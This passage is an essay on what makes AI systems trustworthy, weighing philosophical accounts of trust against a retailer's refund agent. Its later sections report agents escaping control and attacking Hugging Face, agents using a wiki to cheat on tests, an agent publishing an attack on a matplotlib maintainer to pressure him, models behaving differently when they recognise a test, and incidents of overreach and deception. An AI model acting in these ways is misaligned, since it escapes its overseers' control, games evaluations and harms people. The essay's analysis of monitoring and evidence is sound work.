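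*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general and argues that it can be stricter than a demand for transparency. A person might accept the verdicts of a program that labels suspects as criminals because they understand its every step, even though the program is too unreliable to believe.

The theory explains well why people can learn from systems they don't understand. But Goldman's example depends on the same espresso machine being there tomorrow, and a customer of a hosted model may get a different model under the same name. The theory is also about belief. A doctor who believes a program's diagnosis can still decide what to do about it, whereas the refund agent pays out the money itself.

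### Trust in a specific commitment

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to some "contract", and that people should state this contract explicitly. The contract might be that the system gives correct answers, protects privacy or doesn't discriminate by race. Each contract needs its own test, so a retailer that has measured only how accurately its agent handles refunds has no evidence about whether the agent keeps customers' addresses private.

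Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, an experimenter could make the system worse and see whether people's trust falls. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would not change, and neither would the trust of a manager who read one test report and never measured the agent again. They say that trust based on a system's behaviour is in essence trust in the evaluation scheme, so the test has to be trustworthy too.

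### Goodwill, integrity and obligation

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and listed three qualities that make someone worth trusting: ability, benevolence and integrity. An accountant who embezzles skilfully has ability but lacks benevolence and integrity. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply to AI a similar list from personnel security, which includes consistency as a fourth quality. They think that competence, consistency and integrity carry over to AI reasonably well, but that benign intentions are harder to make sense of in a machine.

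The philosopher Annette Baier held that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, gives the example of a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner goes out at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to go out again but doesn't trust her to. Hatherley argues that AI systems have no goodwill or other motives and can't bear moral responsibility. If one misses a fatal illness, people blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. On this view, people can rely on AI but can't trust it, however accurate it is.

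In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) consider such accounts too centred on humans. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its function. That function depends partly on what the designers intended and partly on the benefits that explain why people keep making machines of that kind. If the two conflict, the benefits take priority. A cancer detector whose design makes it ignore simple tumours is therefore untrustworthy, even though it does exactly what its designers specified. By the same reasoning, a supplier couldn't make a poor refund agent trustworthy by defining its job as ending conversations quickly.

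The account also explains why requirements differ between systems. A credit-scoring system should explain a rejection, because applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A patient may learn little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis, so a diagnostic system can be trustworthy without giving one.

In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) use an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague always brings extra sandwiches to work, others can predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they have no right to complain if he doesn't. Users of an AI system do have a right to expect it to do its job, and Kelp and Simion think this is enough to make trust possible.

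Song (2023) takes a middle position in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, arguing that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. This view is the most useful one for the retailer, whatever the right meaning of "trust". The agent can't promise to announce changes, report failures or pay for mistakes, but its supplier can. The supplier's honesty also matters because the supplier often produces the evidence of the agent's competence.

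### When a layperson can check the record

In 2001, Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The novice can look at how they argue, what other experts think, their credentials, their interests and their past record. The record seems the least promising, because judging whether an expert's past claims were true appears to require the same expertise. Goldman replied that some claims become easy to check later. A novice can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens.

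A layperson can check an AI system's record only if outcomes become clear within a reasonable time and someone has recorded the failures as well as the successes. Hurricane forecasts meet both conditions. Medical advice often doesn't. A patient whose mole the system classifies as harmless may not learn for years whether that was right, and a patient who has a mole removed may never learn whether it would have caused trouble.

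Personal experience is a poor substitute for a full record. If a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the user notices only a quarter of its errors, the user will count five mistakes and think the chatbot is right 95% of the time.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) conclude that most laypeople need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and under public scrutiny. Certifiers need to know a system's main components and the problems its developers expect, so the system can't be a complete black box to them.

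They also argue that reliability depends on the user. A rescue robot might label an object "door, 100%". Someone who knows the system's limits will treat the label with caution, but an inexperienced police officer might take it as certain. The same output can therefore lead one person to reliable beliefs and another to unreliable ones, so a certifier has to test both how well the robot recognises doors and how well people use it.

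Certifiers don't solve Goldman's problem, since laypeople still have to decide which certifiers to believe. But examining the methods and funding of a few public institutions is easier than assessing every AI product.

### Whether competence is necessary

A low overall success rate can be misleading about whether to trust a system. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, like a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern that the user can learn. Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and half the applicants are salaried and half self-employed. Its predictions are correct for 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed. A loan officer who knows this can follow its predictions for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time.

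Competence is therefore necessary only where someone relies on the system, and the loan officer doesn't rely on this model's judgement of self-employed applicants. But caution can't replace competence. Hawley held that people are trustworthy if they avoid commitments they won't fulfil, which they can do by making very few commitments. Simion and Kelp object that a self-driving car that refuses every destination is not trustworthy. Likewise, a refund agent that passes every request to an employee never pays the wrong amount, but no one can rely on it to handle refunds.

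### Whether competence is enough when little is at stake

For small, reversible decisions, competence is close to sufficient. If each correct refund saves the retailer some money and each wrong one costs it some, the agent is worth using when its success rate is above

cost of an error / (cost of an error + saving from a success)

If an agent saves $2 when it is right and costs $18 when it is wrong, it has to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. If an error costs $2,000, it has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. A user can make this decision from the agent's accuracy and the amounts at stake, without a theory of its goodwill.

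Schmidt and Blatt go further and argue that the stakes affect what counts as a reliable process. In a well-known example they use, someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. That memory seems good enough for knowledge if a mistake would mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. Other philosophers think the stakes change only what the person should do, not what the person knows. On either view, the person should check the opening hours before risking a disaster.

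Even *Trust in AI* (2022), which argues that black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient for trust, proposes combining a system's success rates with an analysis of the risks before deciding how much human involvement to keep.

That analysis should cover the worst thing the system could do with its access, which may have little to do with its assigned task. Sorting a company's email is low-stakes work, but it becomes high-stakes if the agent has the password to the company's bank account. Small errors can also add up if they all go in the same direction, for instance if the refund agent repeatedly underpays customers who write poor English.

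### Doing well at the wrong thing

Critics of Simion and Kelp point to YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it might do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and their account would seem to imply that it is trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a criminal can be a trustworthy gang member. They add that moral norms apply to the people who use the recommender, and may be a reason not to use it. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a system can be trustworthy in their sense and still be bad to rely on.

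In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In another incident that year, agents took over a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*). The agents used the wiki partly to cheat during tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

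These agents did not lack skill. Less capable agents would have had more trouble attacking another company or using an abandoned website as a message board. Higher scores on tests of hacking or teamwork would have been a reason to expect such behaviour to do more damage.

Recognising what an owner would allow could reasonably be counted as a skill, in which case the agents were incompetent. But if competence includes everything an owner wants, it is sufficient for trust almost by definition, and a benchmark that checks only whether an agent finished its task doesn't measure competence in this sense. The retailer would still need separate evidence about how the agent behaves.

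Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A better programming score would not have protected against this, since even excellent code would not have excused the attack.

### Knowing one's own limits

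*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for justified reliance. It also requires a system to recognise and communicate the limits of its own reliability, which philosophers call second-order competence. A system can have either ability without the other. It may answer correctly but overstate its certainty, or make something up but correctly warn that it is unverified.

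A less accurate agent can be the better one to leave unsupervised. Suppose one agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong but sends 150 doubtful cases to an employee, including 80 of its errors. If the employee handles all 150 correctly, 20 errors remain. A second agent gets 50 wrong but never expresses doubt, so all 50 remain. The first agent takes more staff time but leaves fewer than half as many errors uncorrected.

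Karnatak and colleagues want a warning to include what the user should do about the problem, such as checking a particular document. The system should also maintain its warning when the user pushes back. If an agent correctly doubts a customer's claim about a missing parcel but drops its doubt because the customer insists, it has not helped the retailer.

They add two conditions. Users must be able to inspect and challenge the basis of an answer, and the system must not dismiss the knowledge or experience of the people it affects. They have not turned these conditions into a validated test, so buyers can't yet use them to compare products.

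An agent that knows the limits of its skill may still do things it isn't permitted to do. For example, it may correctly judge that it can break into a website when it has no permission to do so.

### What a passed test shows about conduct

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because an agent that would misbehave with real customers might still pass.

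Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would seriously misbehave in use, and a test catches 95% of such agents. If the agent passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to about 0.6%. But if half the agents that would misbehave recognise the test and act well during it, a pass reduces the chance only to 5.5%. Repeating the test won't bring it below about 5.3%, because the agents that recognise the test pass every time. To lower it further, testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as observations of real use.

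Test recognition is less of a problem for inferring skill from a high score, because a model can't solve a hard problem merely by noticing that it is being tested. It may be able to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did, but if testers rule out cheating, a high score still shows that the model can do the work. A model with a low score might have an ability that it didn't use.

### Whether conduct can be measured like skill

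A defender of measurement can reply that honesty and restraint are also patterns of behaviour, so people can record them over time, as they already do with employees and suppliers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) scores incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to conceal this. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived people, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

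The reply is largely right, and it is a good reason to monitor agents' actions as well as their results. But METR's finding partly reflects how incidents get onto such a list, since nobody could document a case in which an agent erased all the evidence.

A public record of conduct also depends on disclosure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI didn't initially disclose the wiki incident because the company considered it similar to cases it had already shared. OpenAI has since said the industry needs standards for reporting such incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who points out that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. If companies can decide that a new case is too similar to an old one to report, outsiders can't calculate how often such cases happen.

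The evidence available to companies themselves may also be getting worse. They can look for bad conduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much this text can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

It also isn't always clear whether a system's record still applies after an update. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a retrained system remains the same system if it has the same function, meets the same criteria of trustworthiness and keeps a compatible level of it. This definition is sensible, but the retailer would still have to test whether the new version is about as trustworthy as the old one before relying on the old record.

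A record of good conduct in a limited role is also weak evidence about conduct in a more powerful one. An agent that has never misused a $100 refund limit has had no opportunity to misuse a $10,000 one. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders, people who use their access to harm an organisation, turn against it after joining. Checks at hiring can't catch harmful plans that people form later.

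Rare failures are hard to rule out with any record, and a long accurate record can make them harder to notice. Martin and Mercer warn that if a language model is right most of the time, people may overlook one very damaging lie. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) discusses an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which links trusting a system with not monitoring it. On that account, as a system's successes build trust, people gradually stop making the checks that would reveal a failure.

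Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong, or about one every ten days. Employees can find all of these mistakes if they check every refund. After a good first few weeks, the manager reduces the checks to a random 1% of refunds. The sample then has a 69% chance of containing no serious mistakes in a year, though the agent will have made about 36. The manager may take the clean year as a reason to check even less.

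The retailer can avoid this by basing its checks on how much harm an action could do. It can reduce the checks on $10 refunds as the record grows, while an employee still approves large payments and changes to the agent's permissions. A separate program should keep the logs, and the agent should not be able to edit them.
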